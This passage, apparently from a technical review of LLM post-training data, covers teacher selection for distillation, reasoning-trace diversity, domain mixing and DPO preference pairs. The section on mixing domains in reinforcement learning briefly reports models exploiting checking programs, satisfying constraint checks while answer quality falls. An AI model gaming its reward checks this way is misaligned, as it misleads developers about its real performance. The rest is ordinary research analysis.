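Here $r(D)$ is the average score that a reward model gives a teacher's responses, $L(D, \theta)$ is the student's average loss on them before training, and $\beta$, set to 3, is the weight of the loss. Suppose one teacher's responses have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.8, and another's a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.6. The first teacher gets 10/3.4, or about 2.9, and the second gets 9/2.8, or about 3.2. The second teacher's responses are slightly worse, but it ranks higher because they are easier for this student to learn.

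The measure works well, but compatibility contributes little to it. The measure's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with the ranking after training, compared with 0.871 for the best reward model alone, which has no $\beta$ to adjust. The choice of reward model mattered much more, since the other two that Xu and colleagues tried reached only 0.80 and 0.57.

Results within model families are better evidence for compatibility. The base version of Gemma-2-2B learned more from Gemma-2-2B's own chat version than from any other teacher, including far stronger ones. This isn't useful in practice, because anyone with the chat version already has a finished model, but it is hard to explain by answer quality. Compatibility may also help explain the OpenThoughts3 result, since QwQ-32B and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek-R1 does not. Nobody has tested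 that explanation with a student from another family.

Students also seem to learn mostly what is already within their reach. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) had a student answer each multiple-choice medical question 64 times before training it on a teacher's reasoning. On the MedQA test, the correct option came second in the student's votes on 196 questions, and training fixed 123 of them. The student had never chosen the correct option on another 48, and training fixed 7 of those. Two other tests showed the same pattern. Part of the difference arises because a small improvement is enough to flip a close vote. Still, training fixed so few of the questions the student had never answered correctly that a teacher's skill on them may be wasted.

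Another explanation is that strong models leave out reasoning, or their providers hide it. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 in one step may write only "408". A weaker one writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, and a small student can learn each of those steps.

*TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of missing reasoning most clearly, using the extreme case of training on answers alone. A 9-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way for telecommunications engineering scored 42.2 on telecom mathematics and 35.4 on diagnosing network faults. When fine-tuned on reasoning traces from one general-purpose teacher, it scored 72.0 and 59.0.

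This could explain the poor result for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, as it did with its first reasoning models, the trajectories would contain the commands but little of the thinking behind them. I think the missing reasoning is the most likely cause, but the experiment doesn't test it. A fairly easy test would be to delete the reasoning from GLM-4.7's trajectories and retrain the student.

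Xu and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that GPT-4 did badly as a teacher because its answers are shorter and the judge prefers long ones. Length can explain at most part of the result, because GPT-4 also came last on the win rate that corrects for length. With agents, students do seem to learn more from longer examples. Raoof and colleagues built two training sets of about 145 million tokens, one from trajectories with at least five turns and one from a random selection. The set of long trajectories had a third fewer examples, yet the student trained on it averaged 18.0, compared with 14.5 for the random selection. So a teacher that finishes most tasks in a few commands could be worse because its examples are short. But tasks that take many turns are also harder, and the difference may come from the tasks.

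The last explanation is that small students lack the capacity to learn from strong reasoners. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small models do have this difficulty, and it tests two forms of the problem separately. It first compares long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size. It then compares a large teacher with a small one within the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The ten students range from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

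Limited student capacity plausibly explains the results of Xu and colleagues, whose students were all small, but it fits the other cases less well. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 both write long traces, and a 7-billion-parameter student learned a great deal from either. Kimi K2.5 is a stronger model than GLM-4.7, but in the agent experiment an 8-billion-parameter student learned about equally well from each. If the gap in ability were the main problem, Kimi K2.5 should have been the worse teacher.

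### One teacher or several?

Different teachers may solve the same problem in different ways, and a student that has seen more methods has more to try when one fails. But when the number of examples is fixed, each example from an additional teacher replaces one from the best teacher.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested this with reinforcement learning included. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on solutions to puzzles that a program can check, keeping the number of solutions fixed and drawing them from one to five teachers. Every student then went through the same reinforcement learning on problems from OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark. The final test was 265 OMEGA problems that combine skills in ways the training problems did not. These are the percentages of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, a measure called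 pass@64:

| Kinds of puzzle in the SFT data | One teacher | Five teachers | Best number of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.4 | 46.4 | Two (48.3) |
| 399 | 34.0 | 47.2 | Four (50.9) |

Students with two to five teachers beat the student with one in all 56 comparisons, but these comparisons are not independent. Zhang and colleagues trained only ten models, one per configuration. The 56 comparisons combine four numbers of teachers, two sets of puzzles and seven numbers of attempts, and the results for different numbers of attempts reuse the same answers.

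A more serious problem is that the choice of teachers changes with their number. The sweep added teachers in a fixed order, starting with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and then Qwen3-8B. If the first teacher suited this student badly, adding almost any other would help. Ruling this out would require training students on each of the other four teachers alone.

The team's other experiments mostly show the same pattern, with some exceptions when the students had many attempts. They also suggest that adding more teachers soon stops helping. After reinforcement learning on a different set of reasoning tasks, students with two teachers solved an average of 30.4% of the problems per attempt on four mathematics tests, compared with 21.5% for students with five. The three added teachers were probably worse for this student than the first two.

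One experiment controls for the number of solutions per prompt. A student trained on twelve solutions per prompt from twelve teachers solved 35.2% of a set of puzzles within 64 attempts, compared with 28.0% when all twelve solutions came from a single teacher. The number of solutions therefore does not fully explain the benefit of using several teachers, though the single teacher could have been a poor choice.

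### Variety without several teachers

Zhang and colleagues then measured variety directly. A program labels each step of a solution by type, such as computation, checking or backtracking, and summarises the order of the steps as a vector. It builds a diverse training set by clustering the vectors and picking solutions that are far apart within each cluster, and a narrow set by picking the solutions closest to the average. Both sets come from the same pool, so the comparison doesn't depend on choosing a good or bad list of teachers.

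With Olmo 3 7B as the student, training on the diverse set gave a score 16.9 points higher after reinforcement learning, measured with eight attempts per problem on kinds of puzzle absent from the SFT data. When a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote every solution, the diverse selection still led by 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics benchmarks. These results are better evidence that varied reasoning prepares a model for reinforcement learning than the comparisons of different numbers of teachers. A developer may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of diversity by sampling one good teacher many times and keeping solutions that differ.

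The narrow set is an artificially weak baseline, because few developers would choose near-identical solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random selection and several other methods on three public reasoning datasets. Their method performed best on all three, but the relative gains were 1.2% to 10.8%. Selecting from 2.1 million solutions took only about three hours on ordinary processors.

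The proposed reason is that diverse solutions leave the student with more prompts on which some attempts succeed and others fail, the only ones that reinforcement learning can use. With $G$ attempts and a probability $p$ of success on each, the chance of a mixed result is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G$$

Suppose two students each have 50% accuracy after SFT. The first always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, so it never gets a mix of right and wrong answers to the same prompt. The second has an even chance on every prompt, so with eight attempts at each, it gets mixed results on over 99% of them. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve the second student far more, even though both have the same accuracy.

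Direct evidence for this is limited so far. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on diverse solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of the prompts, compared with 46.9% for the student trained on similar solutions. But the test used 64 prompts, so the difference is only five prompts (35 versus 30).

### When the ranking changes after reinforcement learning

The telecom project gives a striking example of why accuracy after SFT can mislead. Wang and colleagues compared a training set from a single general-purpose teacher with one from several teachers:

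| Training set | Mathematics after SFT | Mathematics after RL | Fault diagnosis after SFT | Fault diagnosis after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 72.0 | 65.2 | 59.0 | 72.9 |
| Several teachers | 68.0 | 75.0 | 42.0 | 75.0 |

After SFT, the model trained on the single-teacher set scored higher on both tests, by 17 points on fault diagnosis. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the order had reversed, so choosing between the two sets by their SFT results would have led to the worse model.

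Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to teacher diversity, but their design can't isolate its effect because the two sets also differ in how the teachers reasoned. In the multi-teacher set, the traces for mathematics include Python calculations that a program re-ran and checked. The traces for fault diagnosis go through a fixed list of rules and end in a fixed format. The single teacher used one generic style for everything.

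Variety is an odd explanation for fault diagnosis in particular, since every trace in the multi-teacher set follows the same rules. A simpler explanation is that the student learned a checkable procedure during SFT, applied it badly at first, and improved with practice. To test the effect of using several teachers, the team would have to compare them with a single teacher given the same procedures and checks.

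### How to choose

Benchmark scores and compatibility measures are both imperfect, so the safest way to choose a teacher is to test the candidates on the actual student. A developer can shortlist three or four models whose licences allow this use and whose reasoning is visible, have each answer the same few thousand prompts, and train a copy of the student on each set of answers with the same settings. To compare five teachers for agents, Raoof and colleagues needed about 800 GPU-hours of student training, at 160 GPU-hours per run, not counting the compute used to generate the trajectories.

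Reading some of the student's outputs can help a developer decide whether to drop a teacher. If the student has stopped producing readable code, as may have happened with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, changing the format of an otherwise good set of answers could make it usable. The developer should also look at each test separately, because two teachers with equal averages can be good for different things.

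If reinforcement learning will follow, the two or three best students should each get a short run of it before the developer chooses a teacher. Accuracy after SFT is useful for discarding very bad teachers, but a lead of a few points at that stage may not last. It also helps to record how many prompts give mixed results, using several hundred prompts instead of 64.

A mixture of teachers is worth testing separately, with the same number of examples as the single-teacher sets. It should have to beat the best of its teachers alone, since beating a weaker one shows only that the weaker one was a bad choice. If no mixture beats the best teacher, the next thing to try is a varied selection of that teacher's own solutions.

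## Do domains help or hurt each other, and can the proportions be calculated?

Developers of a general assistant have to combine domains such as mathematics, code and chat, and data for one domain can change how well the model does in another. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied this early and in some detail in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K RFT), programming (Code Alpaca) and chat (ShareGPT). They trained on each dataset alone and on all three together, using 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 or all of the data.

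Each mixed model saw the same amount of mathematics data as the matching mathematics-only model, plus code and chat, so the comparison shows the effect of the other domains. The mixture generally gave better results than mathematics alone with 1/256 of the data, but worse results with all of it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the switch came somewhere between 1/64 and 1/16. A likely reason is that a model with very few examples is still learning to answer requests at all, which any domain can teach. After that, the other domains probably help less and can pull the model towards different habits.

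When Dong and colleagues kept all the mathematics and code data and increased the chat data, from ShareGPT, from 1/256 to the full set, mathematics scores hardly changed. Code scores fluctuated, which they attribute to ShareGPT containing some code in a different format. Domains may therefore interfere most when they contain similar requests answered in different ways.

Models trained on one domain after another forgot the earlier domains. Dong and colleagues instead proposed training first on mathematics and code, then on chat with a small share of mathematics and code mixed back in. This reduced both the forgetting and the conflict between domains.

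The Olmo team also had some success with training in stages. In *Olmo 3*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 47.8 on ten tests when the team trained it on reasoning traces first, and 44.5 without that stage. The extra stage raised its score by 5.6 points on MATH and 3.7 on IFEval. It also added much more training data, so the order may not have caused the gains.

### Help and harm from the same data

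The Olmo team's tests of adding one category of data to a fixed base set show help and harm side by side. Every addition raised the average, but not every separate score:

| Training set | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval-type code test | MBPP | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| + Persona instructions | 64.1 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
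| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 58.3 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| + Aya (multilingual) | 54.4 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| + Safety | 53.8 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| + SYNTHETIC-2 | 66.5 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 53.4 |

Adding the persona instructions nearly doubled the IFEval score but lowered the first code score by more than ten points. Three other additions also lowered that code score. The MATH score barely changed except with the addition of SYNTHETIC-2.

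The extra training could explain some of the gains, but it doesn't explain the losses well, since the model still trained on every code example in the base set. The harm may also be limited to part of what the first test measures. On MBPP, which also tests short Python programs, the persona instructions lowered the score by less than a point and the WildChat data raised it. The model may have kept most of its programming ability but stopped doing something the first test depends on, such as formatting its answer in a certain way.

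The result recurred in a separate test for the non-reasoning model, with a different base set. Adding instruction-following data raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 and lowered the same kind of code score from 23.2 to 14.6. It also raised GSM8K from 30.1 to 42.2, slightly more than adding mathematics data did (39.7). This would be hard to guess from the category names, which is a good reason to measure each domain's effect on all the others.

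### Mapping transfer between tasks

*A helps B while B hurts A* describes a systematic way to do this. Siboni and Rostami had GPT-5-mini turn 110 research papers on motor control into eight types of task, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which combine several facts) and critiques of methods. Every task came from the same papers, so differences in subject matter could explain less of the result than in most studies.

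They then ran 751 fine-tuning runs, mostly on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each run had exactly 6,000 examples, split equally among some of the task types, with none from the task they wanted to test. For each target task $T$, they fitted

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S \in M} \beta_{S \to T}$$

where $y_T(M)$ is accuracy on $T$ after training on the set of sources $M$, $\mu_T$ is a constant, and $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the effect of including source $S$. The collection of these effects, each measured relative to the average source, is the transfer map.

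Two tasks often affect each other differently. With the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, while replacing an average source with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Of the 28 pairs of tasks, 14 had clearly different effects in the two directions, and in 3 of those the effect was positive in one direction and negative in the other. Results for a Mistral model were similar. This asymmetry is a problem for methods that choose sources by their similarity to the target, because similarity is the same in both directions.

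A single source can also undo the benefit of the rest. Training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by almost ten points compared with training on an average source. Training on all seven other tasks raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, but leaving out critiques and two other tasks raised it to 34%.

To test the map, Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before training on new mixtures. They predicted that dropping the harmful sources would help in all eight tests on withheld targets. It helped in six, by up to 13.8 points, and the other two showed losses of about one point, which could be noise. Their predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for always predicting no change.

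This is good evidence that a developer can measure transfer well enough to choose sources, but weaker evidence about why the sources help or hurt, because a mixture with fewer sources also has more examples from each. An automatic rule scored the open answers by their similarity to GPT-5-mini's, so some of the measured effects may come from wording. A mixture chosen for one target also scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than a mixture of all the sources. A developer of a general assistant therefore can't just drop whatever hurts one skill, and has to decide how much of each domain to include.

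### Calculating the proportions

Most teams still set proportions by hand, adjusting them over several rounds of training, as the Olmo and Tülu 3 teams did. This is flexible, and people can notice problems that don't show up in an average score. But with five domains and proportions set in steps of 10%, there are 1,001 possible mixtures, and a team can try only a handful.

Data Mixing Optimization, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces most of those trials with a fitted curve. It extends the power law for dataset size by counting data from other domains as a smaller amount of in-domain data. The predicted validation loss for domain $i$ is

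$$\tilde{L}_i = C_i \left( N_i + k_i (N - N_i)^{\alpha_i} \right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of tokens from domain $i$ and $N$ is the total. The term with $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the transfer from the other domains, and $E_i$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The objective is to choose the weights $w_i = N_i/N$ that give the lowest sum of the predicted losses:

$$\min_{w} \sum_i \tilde{L}_i \qquad \text{with } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i w_i = 1$$

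Li and colleagues needed 13 small training runs to fit the constants for instruction following, mathematics and code. They started with 660,000 tokens per domain, then changed one domain at a time to a third, half, twice or three times that amount.

The fitted transfer between domains is tiny. With the constants fitted for Llama-3.2-3B, 10 million tokens from other domains are equivalent to about 980 tokens of instruction data, or 54 tokens of mathematics. Because the constants $k_i$ are positive, the formula can't represent one domain hurting another. In effect, it treats the domains as separate except that they compete for space in the training data.

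That makes a two-domain case easy to work out. Suppose a developer has 10 million tokens to divide between instruction data and mathematics. The fitted constants are $C = 1.1562$, $\beta = 0.0510$ and $E = 1.0967$ for instructions, and $C = 0.7512$, $\beta = 0.0430$ and $E = 1.4934$ for mathematics. Ignoring the negligible transfer, the best split is where one more token of either kind lowers the total loss equally:

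$$\frac{C_1 \beta_1}{N_1^{1+\beta_1}} = \frac{C_2 \beta_2}{N_2^{1+\beta_2}}$$

The solution is about 6.1 million tokens of instruction data and 3.9 million of mathematics. These are the predicted losses for that split and three others:

| Instructions : mathematics | Instruction loss | Mathematics loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 1.608 | 1.908 | 3.516 |
| 61 : 39 | 1.618 | 1.885 | 3.502 |
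| 50 : 50 | 1.623 | 1.880 | 3.504 |
| 10 : 90 | 1.668 | 1.871 | 3.539 |

The calculated split beats an equal one by only about 0.001, so the exact proportions hardly matter here. The instruction share in this example only falls from 62% with 1 million tokens to 61% with 200 million, although Li and colleagues emphasise that the best weights depend on the budget. The developer's priorities matter more, since counting the mathematics loss twice would reduce the instruction share from 61% to 45%.

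For their main result, they compared their calculated weights with a grid search, which means training on many mixtures and keeping the best. With the calculated weights, the loss in each domain was on average 0.66% higher than the lowest the grid search found for that domain. In the example above, an equal split is also within about 0.75%, on average, of the lowest losses in the table, so a gap of 0.66% could come from a very good mixture or an ordinary one. The method's best feature may be that it needs few runs. Its main weakness is that it minimises loss, and a lower loss doesn't always bring better benchmark scores.

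In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict benchmark scores directly and allow for the possibility that a domain lowers them. They divided Tülu 3's SFT data into five domains and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model 512 times, on 100,000 examples each time. For every run, they drew a random pool of data, measured its difficulty, complexity and writing quality, and then chose the domain proportions at random. Because the proportions did not depend on the pool, the researchers could estimate how raising one domain's share changes the score for a given kind of pool. One version of the method weights each domain in proportion to its estimated benefit and excludes domains with a negative estimate. Another scores 100,000 candidate mixtures and averages the best 100.

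They then applied the result to 800,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Equal split | CausalMix (search version) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 60.9 | 59.4 |
| Reasoning | 64.6 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Code | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Instruction following | 68.6 | 67.5 |
| Safety | 53.5 | 61.0 |
| Average | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Average on unseen benchmarks | 49.6 | 48.0 |

The higher average comes entirely from code and safety, and the other four scores fell slightly. On benchmarks not used to choose the mixture, the equal split did better than every other method in the comparison, including CausalMix and Data Mixing Optimization. If every run made the same number of passes over its data, the 512 trial runs of the small model would take four to five times the compute of the final run. An equal split needs no trials, so this is a disappointing result for calculated proportions.

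### Stopping domains at different times

How much a model learns from each source depends on the number of training passes as well as the proportions. Teams normally train on the whole mixture for a fixed number of passes, although some tasks take longer to learn than others. In one run in *MSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on a set of algebra problems peaked after 1.25 passes and accuracy on science questions after 2.75. Stopping both at the same point therefore overtrains the model on algebra or undertrains it on science.

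The method trains on all the tasks for a while and finds the one whose validation accuracy peaked first. It then returns to the checkpoint at that peak, removes that task from the mixture and continues training on the rest. Repeating the search after each removal matters in principle, because removing one of ten tasks moved the best stopping points of the others by 0.91 passes on average.

Stopping training on different tasks at different times gave an average accuracy of 63.7% across six models and ten tasks, compared with 61.9% for standard training. A simpler version, which finds all the stopping points in one preliminary run, reached 63.4%, so most of the gain comes from stopping tasks at different times. The model forgot some of each task after it was removed, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from avoiding overtraining. The evidence covers only 9,000 to 27,000 examples,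 mostly multiple-choice questions. The reported scores also seem to come from the same validation data used to decide when to drop a task, which would favour the method.

### Do small trials predict large runs?

All of these methods depend on small trials predicting the results of larger runs, which can differ in model size or amount of data. The evidence on model size is fairly encouraging. *A helps B while B hurts A* reports that transfer maps for four smaller Qwen3 models correlated with the 32-billion-parameter map at 0.76 to 0.92. Mixtures chosen with the large model beat training on everything in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller ones. A map based on 24 runs, which took about 22 GPU-hours at the largest size, kept 96% of the full map's benefit. However, every run used 6,000 examples, so these results don't cover larger datasets. Maps also carried over poorly to a second collection of papers,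 on cancer treatment, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.55.

Trials with less data are a worse guide. The effects that Dong and colleagues measured changed from help to harm as the datasets grew, so a source that helps in a trial on a few hundred examples could hurt in the full run. Tang and colleagues provide a more direct test. When they trained the small model on 100,000 examples, it averaged 28.0 with the best of their 512 trial mixtures and 27.0 with an equal split. With 400,000 examples, the same model averaged 26.1 with that mixture and 30.5 with the equal split. Some of this reversal is probably noise, since the best of 512 runs is likely to have been lucky and the small model's safety scores varied widely.

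Repetition may be another cause. Suppose a final run will process 160,000 examples, 10% of them from a source that has only 1,600. The run will go through that source ten times. A trial with 10,000 examples and the same proportions will use less than two thirds of the source, without repeating any of it. If repetition reduces the source's value, the trial will make the source look better than it will be in the full run.

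Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested this in pretraining, not post-training. They mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with a large collection of web pages and looked for the proportions that gave the lowest loss on Wikipedia text. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the estimate of the best share of web pages from a trial with 1/16 of the tokens was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also cut the Wikipedia set to 1/16 of its size, so that the model repeated it as often as in the full run, the error fell to 0.10. In the example above, this would mean keeping only 100 of the 1,600 examples for the trial.

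The correction worked well for models with 124 million parameters or more but made the single-trial prediction worse for one with 30 million. Extrapolating from two uncorrected trials of different lengths was about as accurate as using one corrected trial but took about three times as many tokens. It is unclear how far the result applies to SFT, where Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating a small set can help a great deal. But SFT mixtures often combine tiny sources with very large ones, and it is easy to shrink every source by the same factor in a trial.

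### Mixing domains in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, training on a narrow set of tasks can teach the model to satisfy the checking program at the expense of other qualities. When the Olmo team trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, the AlpacaEval score for open-ended answers fell as the IFEval score rose. The program checks only the constraints, so a poor response can still pass.

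Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat gave about the same IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The team credits the chat prompts, for which a judge model rewards well-formed answers. In each domain, the model earned less training reward on the mixture than when trained on that domain alone, yet it did no worse on the benchmarks, so training reward was a poor guide to choosing the mixture. Some of the extra reward in the single-domain runs probably came from exploiting the checks.

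The team set the proportions by hand because these runs were too slow and expensive for a systematic search. They trained on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps, kept the promising datasets and combined the domains in roughly equal amounts. The final set has 30,186 prompts each for mathematics and instructions, about 23,000 for code and about 21,000 for chat.

Some of the trade-off remained even with mixing. When the team extended training of the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on IFBench, another test of following exact instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

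Transfer between kinds of task can also be surprisingly strong in reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues trained the same agent separately on each of eight sources, and the final average scores differed by up to 7.6 points, compared with about 2.0 points between repeated runs. More than half of that spread comes from the top source, pymethods2test, as the other seven are within 3.4 points of one another. Its puzzles have solutions of about 20 lines and don't involve searching a large project or editing several files. Yet the agent trained on them solved 35.7% of the SWE-Bench sample of real software bugs, compared with 24.3% for the agent trained on SWE-smith's synthetic bugs.

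Raoof and colleagues suggest that the agent learned a short routine from the puzzles, in which it explores, makes a change and submits it instead of searching in long loops. They did not train on combinations of the eight sources, so it is unclear whether adding bug-fixing tasks to the puzzles would have strengthened or weakened that routine.

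## Preference data: how many pairs, and from which models

Preference training uses a better and a worse response to each prompt, so a developer has to choose a source for both responses. Some experiments suggest that neither has to be very good, which casts some doubt on the view that the teacher's responses matter most.

### The DPO loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the standard loss, which for one pair is

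$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole response, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns the margin $m$ into a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ is often between 0.03 and 0.1, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

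At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 8. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the loss is 0.31. But the loss is also 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 15. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the model less likely to write the chosen response.

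The gradient shows what the model learns from a pair:

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta \, \sigma(-m) \, \big[ \nabla \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

DPO trains only on the tokens from the point where the chosen and rejected answers first differ, whereas SFT trains on the whole chosen answer. For example, the chosen answer to 17 × 24 might be "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408", and the rejected one "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398". Before the 68 or 58, both answers have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients cancel. The model therefore learns nothing from a pair of identical answers. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which scales each pair's gradient, also falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the model already separates well soon contribute little.

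### How developers build pairs

UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, set a pattern that several open recipes followed. It has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, from a pool of different models, and GPT-4 scored the responses. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated version of the process:

1. Pick four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary models of various sizes, and have each answer the prompt.
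2. Have GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
3. Average the four ratings. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response becomes the rejected one.

If the averages are 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2, the gap between chosen and rejected could range from 0.25 to 2.5, depending on the random draw.

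Tülu 3 also added on-policy data. For some prompts, it paired a response from the SFT model about to be trained further with one from a model in the pool. The source labelled on-policy has 19,444 pairs, or 7% of the 271,409 in the final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The Olmo team could not easily draw responses from many models for its reasoning model, because few open models write visible reasoning traces. Instead, it had Qwen3 32B write every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B write every rejected one, with no judge to compare them. The prompts came mostly from the team's SFT sources. The small model must sometimes give the better answer, but the chosen response is usually better, since the 32B model averaged 83.2 on the team's tests and the 0.6B model averaged 35.1.

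The two responses in a pair also differ in ways that nobody meant to teach, such as length. Larger models tend to write longer answers, and in a fifth of the Olmo team's pairs, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one by more than about 550 tokens. For its non-reasoning model, the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered some benchmark scores, especially in mathematics, but the model with shorter answers ended up better after reinforcement learning.

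### Five open datasets compared

Teams usually test a preference set on their own model with their own settings. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, instead trained the same models on five open sets with the same settings. Tülu 3's set and ORPO are general, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only code. The averages cover 14 benchmarks, and the last row is a mixture that they built from all five:

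| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen-2.5-7B, average | Llama, IFEval | Llama, MATH | Llama, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 72.5 | 12.1 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 22.7 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 20.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 71.6 | 18.8 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 73.9 | 14.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 69.9 | 15.1 | 70.7 |
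| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 23.6 | 69.1 |

Tülu 3's set was the best of the five originals for these two students and six others. It is also nearly seven times the size of ORPO, which has about 40,000 pairs, so the same settings probably meant much longer training. The ranking is useful to someone choosing a dataset, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of quality. The code pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score by 13 points and lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 10. Qwen's ARC-Challenge score hardly changed. None of the 14 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the comparison can't show whether pairs from many models make a student less safe.

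Djuhera and colleagues then checked the labels with an independent reward model (a model trained to score responses). In the four sets other than the code pairs, it scored the chosen response higher only 70–80% of the time. Judges disagree about this often anyway, so the mismatches are not necessarily labeling errors. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. HelpSteer has a clearer problem, which is that the reward model gave many of its chosen and rejected responses nearly equal scores. As the DPO loss would suggest, training on HelpSteer brought the smallest average gain for Qwen and one of the two smallest for Llama.

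The first version of UltraMix contained 170,000 pairs after duplicates were removed. Each had a good or excellent prompt, a label that matched the reward model's scores, and a fairly high score for the chosen response. Llama averaged 54.2 after training on these pairs, barely above its score with the full Tülu 3 set, and did worse on IFEval, MATH and code. The final version added 17,000 pairs in mathematics and code, and 3,000 pairs with slightly weaker prompts that asked for information or reasoning. It has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than Tülu 3's set, but all eight students averaged 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with it.

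That result is consistent, and better than the half-point gains of the team's earlier SFT mixture, TuluTalk, but its cause is less clear. By the paper's figures, the combined share of mathematics and code fell from 42% to 37% when the team added 17,000 such pairs, which can't happen unless the team also removed other pairs of that kind. Most of UltraMix also comes from Tülu 3's set, so it is closer to a cleaned version of that dataset, with additions, than to an even mixture of five sources.

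### More pairs don't always help

In *Tulu 3*, scores on several tests rose as the number of unique prompts grew. *Tulu 3* also tested enlarging UltraFeedback without new prompts. Each prompt has four responses, which can form six pairs, so 64,000 prompts can yield about 383,000 pairs. Training on all of them gave about the same average score as training on one pair per prompt, with slight drops on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. The extra pairs only rearranged responses that the dataset already had, whereas the 16 answers per question that worked well in the SFT experiments were new text. The experiment did not test what new responses to old prompts would add.

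New prompts were slightly better than prompts the model had already seen in SFT, and a combination of both was best. Adding sources had little clear effect. Adding either UltraFeedback prompts or unused WildChat prompts to a mixture of three sources raised the average by about 0.2 points from 61.6. Adding UltraFeedback prompts along with both used and unused WildChat prompts hardly changed it. All 14 results in this comparison lie between 60.5 and 62.3. The paper also lists one combination twice, with averages of 62.3 and 61.3, so either one row is mislabelled or a difference of one point can be noise.

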